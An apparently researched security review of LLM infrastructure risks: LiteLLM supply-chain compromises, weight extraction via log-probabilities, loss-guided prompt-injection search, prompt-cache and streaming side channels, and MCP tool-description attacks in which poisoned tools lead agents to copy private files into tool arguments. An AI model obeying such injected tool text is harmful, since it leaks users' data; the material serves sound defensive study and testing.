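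The stolen data later appeared in a 153 GB archive. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain could appear because of one employee's or contractor's computer, so the figure does not mean attackers broke into 2,488 companies.

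### A second attack through LiteLLM's own release process

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes the new protections, which included signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release. But on October 21, an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version. Earlier that week, the team had temporarily given two engineers wider release permissions so they could deliver fixes daily.

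The attacker had GitHub tokens belonging to three engineers and used one to change the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete records of what had happened. The altered process took its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature identifies who produced a file and cannot guarantee that its contents are safe.

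| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker published them | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's release process |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes to three hours, depending on the source | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker image | Safe | Malicious for up to 2 hours 34 minutes |
| When the code ran | When a program loaded the gateway or, in 1.82.8, whenever Python started | Whenever Python started |

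The October malware looked for much the same passwords and keys, and also for the login files of AI coding assistants such as Codex, Claude and Cursor. It also tried to copy the credentials in the gateway's database. Checking for the infection with pip, Python's standard installer, would start Python and run the malware again, so LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line first.

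During the investigation, LiteLLM changed its explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. The company first suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw to enter an internal copy of the gateway and had taken the tokens from its logs. The logs could contain tokens because Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that passed through the gateway. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May.

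LiteLLM (2026) describes an earlier bug, from March, that could write callers' API keys to the gateway's logs when an operator used certain custom safety checks. Administrators and anyone with access to the connected monitoring system could read those logs. An operator who carefully protects the gateway's key store may therefore still leave copies of the keys in logs that many more people can open.

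Pinning an older version would have kept out the malicious packages in both March and October, but it can leave ordinary flaws unpatched. After the March attack, LiteLLM confirmed that version 1.82.6 contained no malware and recommended it as safe. That version later proved to have CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' API keys. Users who stayed on it to avoid another malicious release needed to move to 1.83.7 or later.

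## Information leaks through hosted model APIs

A company that uses a hosted API leaves the inference server and its security updates to the provider. But it shares that server with strangers, because anyone with an account can send requests to the same model. Even without faulty code or a stolen key, someone who sends valid requests or watches encrypted traffic can sometimes learn more than the provider intended from a feature meant to help customers.

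| Feature | Why providers offer it | What it can reveal | Who can learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | Developers can see how confident the model is | Part of the model's weights | Customers of the API |
| Fine-tuning reports | Developers can see whether training is working | How close an injected text is to succeeding | Customers who can fine-tune the model |
| Prompt caching | Repeated text costs less and gets a faster reply | Whether someone recently sent a particular text | Customers who share a cache |
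| Streamed replies | Users can read an answer as the model writes it | The topic of a conversation | Anyone who can observe the network traffic |

### How token scores reveal a model's hidden size

Before a model picks its next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the highest scores with the answer, as log-probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that a customer could use these scores to work out some of the model's secret weights.

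At its last step, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, to get the list of scores, z:

z = Wh

W has d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The number d is the model's hidden size, which gives a rough idea of how large the whole model is, and companies often keep it secret. V is much larger than d. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. The model computes each list of V scores from only d numbers.

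As an example, the table gives the secret weights of a toy model with V = 5 and d = 2, along with the model's scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An attacker sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1, so the third prompt adds no new information. Further prompts would not either, because any hidden vector with two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Five unrelated scores could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two. The number of independent ways is the rank of the table of scores, and here it equals d.

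The same argument applies to a real model. Suppose the attacker sends n prompts and places the score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then Q = WH. H has only d rows, so the rank of Q cannot exceed d. With enough varied prompts, the rank reaches d, provided W has rank d, which it almost always does in practice. The attacker can therefore find d by adding prompts until the rank stops rising.

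Computers round their numbers, so a real score list is never an exact mixture of earlier ones. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes, and counted the directions before the contributions suddenly drop to almost nothing. This method gave 2,047 for the open model Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden size is 2,048. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official hidden size is 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

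### Recovering the weights themselves

The attacker can also recover W from the scores, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. In the toy model, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 equal W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix that the attacker does not know. This multiplication preserves the relationships between the five tokens, so the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B in both W and the two columns of scores. But the attacker has (1, 3) for token A and cannot tell that its row in W is (1, 0).

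Even with more prompts, an attacker could recover W only up to a linear transformation. For any invertible matrix G, (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh, so a model with final weights WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce exactly the same scores.

In practice, APIs did not return the whole list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, and each log-probability is the token's score minus an amount that depends on all the scores. But the API also had a setting called logit bias, which let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage the model from using a word. The researchers could use it to push any token into the top five. They compared tokens from the same reply to cancel out the unknown amount, and repeated the requests to fill in the rest of the list.

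With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models in early 2024. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and recovered the final-layer weights of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not extract the final-layer weights of these larger models, but estimated that doing so would have cost $2,000 and $8,000.

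The final layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to the other layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen weights. Still, they were the first outsiders to use two ordinary API settings to extract exact weights from a commercial language model of this kind.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper recommends several such changes, including removing logit bias or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Combining the two made the attack about ten times cheaper, but logit bias alone was enough, so hiding the log-probabilities would not have prevented the attack.

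These prices and models are out of date, but the mathematics still applies to any model whose vocabulary is larger than its hidden size, so the risk depends on what each API returns. In January 2025, *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) noted that some companies returned no log-probabilities, OpenAI returned up to 20 and Cohere returned all of them.

### Training loss as a guide to injected text

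Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular job. A developer uploads sample inputs with the desired answers, and the provider adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. The API reports the training loss, a number that measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. Without it, the developer could not easily tell whether the training was working.

The same loss value can also help an attacker prepare an indirect prompt injection. It shows how close an injected text came to producing the attacker's chosen reply, which the attacker can't tell from the model's replies alone. A program can then try many small changes to the text and keep those that bring the model closer to that reply. This search is much easier with a copy of the model, but companies like Google do not release copies of their main commercial models.

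Labunets and colleagues tested the idea on two of Google's Gemini models, using 40 injected instructions from Meta's PurpleLlama security benchmark. Their program added tokens around each instruction. A control program did the same but received random numbers in place of the loss.

| Injected text | Success against Gemini 1.0 Pro | Success against Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 42.5% | 27.5% |
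| With added tokens, guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| With added tokens, guided by the training loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The control shows that about half of the improvement came simply from trying many variations. The loss added roughly 21 percentage points on each model. For each instruction, the researchers counted the best version their program found, which is reasonable because an attacker could also test versions privately and use only the best.

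The attack succeeded much less often when the injected text tried to send the user to a fake password page, working on only about 10% of those examples with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Texts found with Gemini 1.5 Flash worked more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but texts from the control did too, so using the loss gave no clear advantage there.

The attacks cost less than $10 in total because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. But they took about 15 hours per instruction on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

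The researchers reported the problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google restricted two fine-tuning settings so that customers could no longer make extremely small adjustments to a model or match a reported loss to a single input. These restrictions also give honest developers less control over their training. Labunets and colleagues had warned that any fix would involve such a trade-off, since developers and attackers want the same information.

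The measured success rates are also out of date because they come from old models and from settings that Google has withdrawn. The researchers attacked only Google's interface but found that other companies gave customers similar control over fine-tuning. Google's fix does not protect those companies' models.

### Timing a shared prompt cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of an answer. Many prompts start with the same long text, such as a system prompt and tool metadata, so providers store the results of processing that text and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. This practice, called prompt caching, makes answers start sooner and usually lowers the price for customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models.

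When a model API caches prompts, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If different customers share the cache, one can test whether another has sent a particular text. A cache that holds only a customer's own prompts reveals nothing new to that customer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for this, using two accounts that they controlled:

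1. The "attacker" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters and measures the time until the first token arrives. Nobody has sent this text before, so it cannot be in the cache.
2. The "victim" account sends a different random prompt, up to 25 times in case the provider spreads requests over several servers.
3. The attacker account sends a prompt that matches the victim's for the first 95% of its length and then differs, and measures the time again.
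4. The researchers collect 250 timings of each kind and use a statistical test to decide whether the two groups differ.

The test was positive only if the difference was so large that chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. A positive result for two unrelated accounts meant the provider was sharing its cache between customers.

In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text to numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's own organisation, which matched the companies' documentation.

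The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek reported in its API responses that it was reusing cached text, but the researchers found no measurable difference in speed.

Cache timings also showed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using later ones, a detail the company had never disclosed. Many embedding models do use later tokens, which prevents a server from reusing its cached results for the beginning of a prompt when the ending changes.

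Gu and colleagues could not use the cache to read an unknown prompt. In principle, an attacker could guess a prompt one token at a time and keep each guess that got a faster reply. But one wrong token makes every later guess fail, and the researchers could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because sending a guess caches it.

The list of seven is out of date, because at least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model before the paper came out. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

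### Relays that put their customers in one cache

These limits work only if the provider can tell customers apart. Many developers reach models through a relay, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many providers' models through one account. The relay checks who each customer is but often forwards the request with its own API key, so the provider sees a single organisation and lets all of the relay's customers share a cache.

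Fahey tested this in November and December 2025 with one model from each of three providers. The table gives the results of the tests in which the "victim" and "attacker" had separate accounts.

| Provider | Used directly | Through OpenRouter, default settings | Through OpenRouter, with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | 100% reported hit rate | No sharing found |
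| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% reported hit rate | No sharing found |

The percentages come from a count of cached tokens that some providers include with each response so that customers can check their bills. An attacker who can see this count doesn't need statistics to detect a cached response. The count is also better evidence than timing. When Fahey used a single Groq account directly for both roles, the cached responses were slower than the others, but the count still showed that the cache was working.

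OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see his code. He invited its team to the repository but heard nothing more.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) examined the problem more widely. Its basic test uses four requests from two customers of the same relay, Alice and Bob. Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated text. If only the middle two responses report cached tokens, Bob has read from a cache that Alice filled. Alice's repeat confirms that the cache was working, and Bob's unrelated text rules out the possibility that the provider reports cached tokens for every request.

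The researchers tested five open-source gateways, the software people use to run relays, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the providers. None gave each customer a separate provider key by default, and all five let one customer detect another's text when the two shared a key. On OpenRouter, the researchers found the leak in 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. Those 12 accounted for about a third of the eligible traffic.

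A match does not identify the customer who sent the text, and an attacker can find one only until the provider discards the cached copy. Sun and Xiao put the copy's lifetime at between about five minutes and 24 hours, depending on the provider. The attacker also needs a long text to test, since caching did not apply to anything shorter than 256 or 1,024 tokens. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor make this requirement easier to meet because they put long public instructions, which an attacker can copy, before the user's private request.

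Sun and colleagues also went further than Gu and colleagues by recovering text that the attacking account did not have. On one commercial route, they read eight consecutive positions of a target they had planted. The target held only 16 bits of information (one of 65,536 possibilities), so this falls far short of recovering a stranger's private text, but it shows that the earlier obstacles are not a reliable defence. Whether the method works depends on details such as rate limits and how precisely the provider reports cached tokens, which providers did not design to protect prompts.

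It is hard for a relay to give every customer a separate cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not let customers create more organisations online. Anthropic separates them by workspace when customers use its API directly, but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, which a large relay would soon use up. A relay can instead attach a customer identifier to each request, which must match before the provider reuses cached text. If the identifier takes effect after the public instructions, customers can still share the cached copy of those instructions while their private text stays separate. In the researchers' model, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

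### Why delaying fast replies does not hide them

A provider could also share one cache among all users and delay the replies that use it so that they take as long as the rest, as Gu and colleagues suggested. Sun and Xiao show that this fails because the server still finishes its work early, which speeds up other requests.

Inference servers process waiting requests in batches. When one request can skip some work because its text is in the cache, the requests queued behind it finish sooner. An attacker can therefore test whether a text is cached by sending a request that contains it, along with some short requests, and timing the short ones. This works no matter how long the provider delays its reply to the request containing the tested text. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

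The researchers then replayed a public record of real traffic on one vLLM server, at up to half its capacity. They scored the attack by taking the rate at which it correctly identified cached texts and subtracting the rate at which it mistook uncached texts for cached ones, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With a single attempt, the attack scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

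Random delays have to be very long to hide this signal. On an idle server, reducing the score to 0.1 took average delays of 9 to 16 times the shift the attacker was measuring. A more elaborate defence, *CacheSolidarity* (2026), marks each cached block of text with its owner, but Sun and Xiao found that an attacker could detect the marks.

The researchers tested servers they ran themselves, not commercial APIs. The attacker has to know the text already, and the method works only if no other customer's request arrives during the attacker's burst, which becomes unlikely on a busy server. If a provider spreads requests over many servers without regard to what each has cached, one attempt tests only one of them.

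Their more general argument, which does not depend on these details, is that customers can detect text that strangers have cached if it gives them any noticeable benefit in speed or price. To prevent any leak, a provider can keep the savings for itself or give each group of mutually trusting users its own cache. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches.

### What encrypted replies reveal about their topic

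Caches leak information to other customers. Streaming can leak it to someone who has no account with the provider, such as an internet company, a government or another person on the same public Wi-Fi.

Most chat applications stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Someone observing the network traffic can therefore see the size and timing of each message. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used the sizes to reconstruct parts of AI assistants' replies, and Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of padding to each token.

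In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tried to identify the subject of a conversation without reconstructing any text. They chose the legality of money laundering as a test topic and wrote 100 versions of a question about it with a language model's help. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from message sizes and timing, and tested them on unseen versions.

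The classifiers worked well on most of the models. The researchers scored them out of 100% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations while raising few false alarms. The paper reports scores above 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or higher, though all 17 were above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (81.9% to 84.0%) and Amazon's Nova models (71.2% to 77.5%).

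A government searching for a rare topic would care mostly about false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or considered a case where about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This is an extrapolation, because their test data contained far fewer unrelated conversations per target. Real traffic would also be more varied than their recordings. But an observer could probably do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations.

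### The fixes for streaming, and the evidence since

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and some never answered.

OpenAI and Microsoft add random padding, as Cloudflare had done. When McDonald and Bar Or tested this on a Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-4o mini, the classifier's score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. They concluded that the attack was probably no longer practical with current methods. Their other results help explain why they concluded this after such a small drop. A score in the low 90s can still mean very poor results for a rare topic. In the original tests, the same model scored 93.4%, but an observer trying to find 10% of the target conversations would have been right in only 2.3% of alerts, or about one in 43.

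Two other defences had similar effects on OpenAI's version of the model. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake messages lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. An application can also hide the sequence of sizes by waiting and sending the whole answer at once. The total time still indicates roughly how long the answer was, though, and earlier researchers had used that to infer, for example, the language of a translation.

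The Whisper Leak results for the 28 models predate the providers' fixes, so they do not describe those providers' services today. The underlying leak remains wherever a service streams replies without protection. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. From the traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy (guessing would give 10%). It identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy (guessing would give about 17%).

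These figures do not show whether the 2025 fixes work, because the researchers ran the models on their own server. Their classifier also chose from a short list of possible answers, and the dataset used only 60 prompts. Realistic tests are scarce in this field. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found that researchers test defences on commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

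Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded traffic from groups of AI agents working together on tasks such as fixing software, reviewing contracts and answering medical questions. Each kind of task produced its own pattern of model calls and pauses, and the classifier identified the correct category out of ten up to 90.7% of the time. It could still recognise tasks from the traffic of only one agent in the group. An application that calls a hosted model many times during a job may therefore reveal what the job is, even if each reply reveals little on its own.

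## Why these vulnerabilities are hard to foresee

Many vulnerabilities in LLM applications depend on the circumstances in which a component is used. Prompt caching and streamed replies, for example, worked as designed and leaked information only because other people were using the same server or watching the network. Someone reviewing a single component cannot see what prompts users will type, what other text will be in the model's context, or how each user will set up the software.

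### A different prompt leads to different tool calls

Given the same input, an agent may make different calls from one run to the next, which ordinary programs usually don't. In ChainFuzzer's tests, repairing the wording of the user's request raised the share of runs that completed a dangerous chain from 27% to 95%.

An attack's success also depends on its wording. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 kinds of attack on MCP agents, running each ten times. Two of the attacks used a malicious tool's description to draw the model away from a legitimate tool. Calling the legitimate tool outdated succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the tool, while only describing the malicious tool as the best option succeeded in 50% to 90%.

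Test results also change with the model. In the Chord tests, the same companion tools hijacked GPT-4o about three times as often as Llama 4 Scout. A test result therefore applies to one model version. A developer who uses a hosted API may have to change versions when the provider retires the old one.

The same prompt and model can produce different calls. Ananto and colleagues observed that the testing agent from *VIPER-MCP* (2026) made different choices from run to run even when the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, was set to zero.

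One failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The least reliable attack in Guo and colleagues' tests worked in three of ten runs. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who tries it once will miss it 70% of the time, and would need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Ten runs are too few to measure the rate well, since three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, a tester who tries the attack nine times would still miss it about half the time.

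### How one tool's definition changed the use of another

The attack that worked three times in ten depended on what else was in the model's context:

1. A malicious addition tool has an extra argument called "sidenote". The tool gets the model to read a private file and put the contents there.
2. A division tool also has a text argument called "sidenote". Its description says only that it divides two numbers, with no explanation of what the argument is for.
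3. The user asks for a division. The model has both definitions in its context, takes the meaning of "sidenote" from the addition tool, and passes private data to the division tool.

A reviewer who read the division tool's code would find that it divides two numbers and prints the note if there is one. The reviewer might wonder why a division tool needs a note, but could not tell from the code what the model would put in it. That is specified in another tool's definition, which may come from a different developer.

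In a related attack, the user asked the agent to write a new subtraction tool. The agent modeled it on the malicious addition tool, and the attack succeeded in seven of ten runs. No earlier review could have covered the subtraction tool, because it did not exist yet.

### The same software in different installations

MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for debugging MCP servers, could run commands on a developer's computer without requiring a login. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that this was acceptable on secure networks, the only place its designers intended it to be used. But on macOS and Linux, a browser quirk let websites contact programs that were supposed to be reachable only from the same machine. If a developer visited a malicious page while the Inspector was running, the page's author could therefore take control of the computer. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-49596,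 by checking where each request came from and requiring a session token.

The Inspector had not changed, and developers who kept it off the internet had followed the instructions. They were still at risk if they ran a browser on the same machine, as most developers do.

Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server also depended on the installation. The server checked whether a requested path began with the name of a permitted folder, so permission for the folder "Public" also covered a neighbouring folder named "PublicNotAllowed". The mistake had no effect on a computer without a similarly named neighbouring folder. The second flaw let the assistant follow a symbolic link out of the permitted folder. Cymulate, the security company that documented both flaws, described how an attacker could combine them to change files that the user could not, if the server ran with more privileges than the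 user. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws.

Whether a server needs a login also depends on what it connects to. A server that searches public documentation may not need one, while a server connected to a customer database does. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on April 28, and over 21,000 by May 6. Censys only started looking on April 24, so much of that increase probably reflects its search getting under way. We can't tell much about the danger from the count without checking what each service can do.

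### Counting the combinations

The number of tool sequences a reviewer would have to test grows quickly with each added call. With 50 tools, and without repeating a tool, there are 50 × 49, or 2,450, possible sequences of two calls and 50 × 49 × 48, or 117,600, sequences of three. The order matters because searching the web and then writing a file is a different operation from writing a file and then searching.

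| Tools installed | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 |
| 51 | 2,550 | 124,950 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |

Most of these tool sequences are meaningless, because one tool's data is no use to the next or nobody would ask for those steps together. ChainFuzzer's 20 applications averaged 50 tools each, and it kept about 119 candidate chains per application, or roughly one for every thousand possible pairs and triples of tools in an application of that size.

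Adding a 51st tool creates 100 new ordered pairs and 7,350 new ordered triples. Few will matter, but a reviewer has to re-examine the old tools to find out which. Suppose an assistant can search the web and run scripts from a certain folder, but has no tool that can write to that folder. Text from a web page can't get into the scripts it runs. If the user adds a tool that can save files there, it can, although neither of the original tools has changed.

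Checking only the sequences that include the new tool can miss vulnerabilities, because the new tool's description can also change how the model uses the other tools, as in the division example.

Reviewers may also struggle to find out what is installed. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) notes that applications have no single enforced way to declare which MCP servers they use. The servers may also be short-lived. Padilla concludes that people treat those on the public internet more as temporary services than as stable ones.

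Automation helps, but Ananto and colleagues consider it an open problem to find useful sequences of calls across large collections of tools.

### What severity scores leave out

CVSS scores vulnerabilities one at a time, and a vulnerability's score can depend on which version of CVSS is used. GitHub's advisories rate the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as medium under CVSS 4.0, while GitLab's database rates them as high under CVSS 3.1, according to SiliconANGLE. Cyata attributes the difference to the more detailed method in version 4.0. An administrator who immediately patches only high-severity flaws would have patched these three right away if they used GitLab's ratings, but not if they used GitHub's.

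Whichever rating is right, it applies to every installation, although the risk is much higher where the Filesystem server is also installed. An organisation can adjust a published score for its own systems, but only if it already knows that the combination increases the risk. The Filesystem server worked as intended in Cyata's attack, so its users had no new flaw to look up.

The CVE catalogue can also list one design problem as many vulnerabilities. ITPro reports that OX Security's research on MCP's launch function led to ten CVE identifiers. Someone who read the ten entries separately might attribute them to ten careless developers and miss the unsafe default they have in common. Even if Anthropic is right that application developers are responsible, knowing about the pattern would help anyone starting a new project.

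### Why scanners disagree

Scanners often give conflicting results for the same software, which limits how far they could make up for what a human reviewer misses. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 different MCP servers and made more than 37,000 of them testable at runtime. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and results were inconsistent between scanners.

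A scanner that warns about nearly every server does not help anyone choose between them. Other tests have found scanners that miss nearly all malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120 servers. That test is more than a year old, and the scanner may have improved since.

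*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports an experiment in which neither of two detection programs could reliably distinguish sessions with an attack from those without one. Cisco's MCP scanner, working offline from the tool descriptions, flagged 15.9% of the sessions with an attack and 16.3% of those without one. It missed instructions that the attacker had paraphrased, as well as attacks that changed only a tool's code. The second program monitored the agent's actions as it ran and flagged every session, because its default rules treated the agent's ordinary activity as suspicious.

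Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. Ananto and colleagues compared six scanners on individual servers, and the table gives the number of alerts for four of them. CodeQL, from GitHub, analyses source code, while ToolFuzz checks for tools that fail or give wrong answers.

| Server | ToFu | VIPER-MCP, first stage | CodeQL | Cisco | ToolFuzz | Claude Sonnet 5 |
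|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper search | 20 | 35 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Directus | 7 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Google Workspace | 0 | 0 | 59 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sitecore | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 7 |

Many of CodeQL's alerts in this comparison concerned general coding habits, such as writing sensitive values to a log, so its 59 alerts for Google Workspace do not mean that the server has 59 flaws an attacker can reach. Cisco's rules matched words that suggest a powerful tool, such as one that sends email or runs scripts. ToFu had no working login for Google Workspace or Sitecore and could run very little of their code, so its zeros do not show that those servers are free of flaws.

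The same thing happens with agent skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from only one of three scanners. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry finally judged malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of those, but 75.3% of the skills judged merely suspicious. NVIDIA makes SkillSpector and some of its employees worked on the study, though the low figure for malicious skills is unfavorable to its product. The registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they are not an independent standard of accuracy.

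Scanners are most reliable for vulnerabilities that depend least on context. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a manual check of 294 findings from one scanner, 42 for each of seven types. The scanner was accurate for types it could recognise from a narrow pattern in the code, but inaccurate for types that depend on how the code is used. One person labelled all the findings, but the result makes sense because a scanner that reads one server's code has no information about the rest of the installation.

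### Which flaws people could have predicted

The weaknesses themselves are mostly familiar. Programmers have known about path traversal and command injection for decades, and about SSRF for well over ten years. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution made up most of the 24 CVE records in a study by He and colleagues. In *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser confirmed 93 exploitable flaws in open-source MCP servers. About 26% were SQL injection, 22.5% remote code execution and 19% path traversal.

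Well-known mistakes can still be very serious. Besides the SQL injection flaw in Apache Doris, Akamai found missing authentication and exposed data across the three vulnerable projects. One flaw, CVE-2026-49257 in the server for the Apache Pinot database, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. A developer could have looked for all of these flaws using an ordinary web application checklist.

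Mohiuddin went further in May 2026 and predicted that unrelated teams would keep producing SSRF flaws in MCP servers. Stanciuc reports that five teams had each fixed one by October. In June, Mohiuddin also submitted a draft, under the name Syed, to the body that develops internet standards. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) analyses the types of flaw that keep recurring in MCP servers and proposes precautions. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it has no official standing.

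The prediction was fairly safe. As Stanciuc describes it, it gave no number of teams and no deadline, and the SSRF flaw in Markdownify was already public. Researchers who were not testing his idea provide better support for it than his own five cases do. Both ToFu and Padilla's survey found SSRF in MCP servers, and ToFu also looked for many other flaws.

His broader claim is more doubtful. His preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), describes what he calls a new class of attack, in which an attacker enters through one protocol for AI agents and exploits the trust between it and another to gain more access. The Google and JPMorgan flaws were simpler and required only that a server fail to check an address. Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, considers the attacks a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026),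 an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The cases are good evidence that developers repeat a common mistake, but much weaker evidence of a new kind of attack.

Reviewers can predict quite a lot about a single tool. If it fetches URLs, opens files or builds commands, the likely mistakes are well known, and a tester can look for them before anyone installs it. Reviewers can also assume that a tool that reads text from strangers will eventually pass an attacker's instructions to the model.

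A reviewer cannot know which other tools a user will install, what the model will do with a particular prompt, or which ordinary feature will connect two tools. Cyata's attack on the Git server relied on a setting that makes Git run a command. Experienced Git users knew about the setting, but someone reviewing the Filesystem server would have had little reason to think about Git. A reviewer could have described the danger in advance as "a tool that can write files next to a tool that acts on them", but the exact attack path was much harder to foresee.

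### Finding flaws with language models

Language models have made searching for such flaws much faster. On a random sample of 500 servers, the pipeline in *VIPER-MCP* took an average of about 15 minutes per server, from analysing the source code to trying out exploits, and more than 90% of the servers took under half an hour. At that average rate, one computer could work through 1,000 servers in about 11 days. Akamai also used an AI-supported program to review its roughly 300 official servers.

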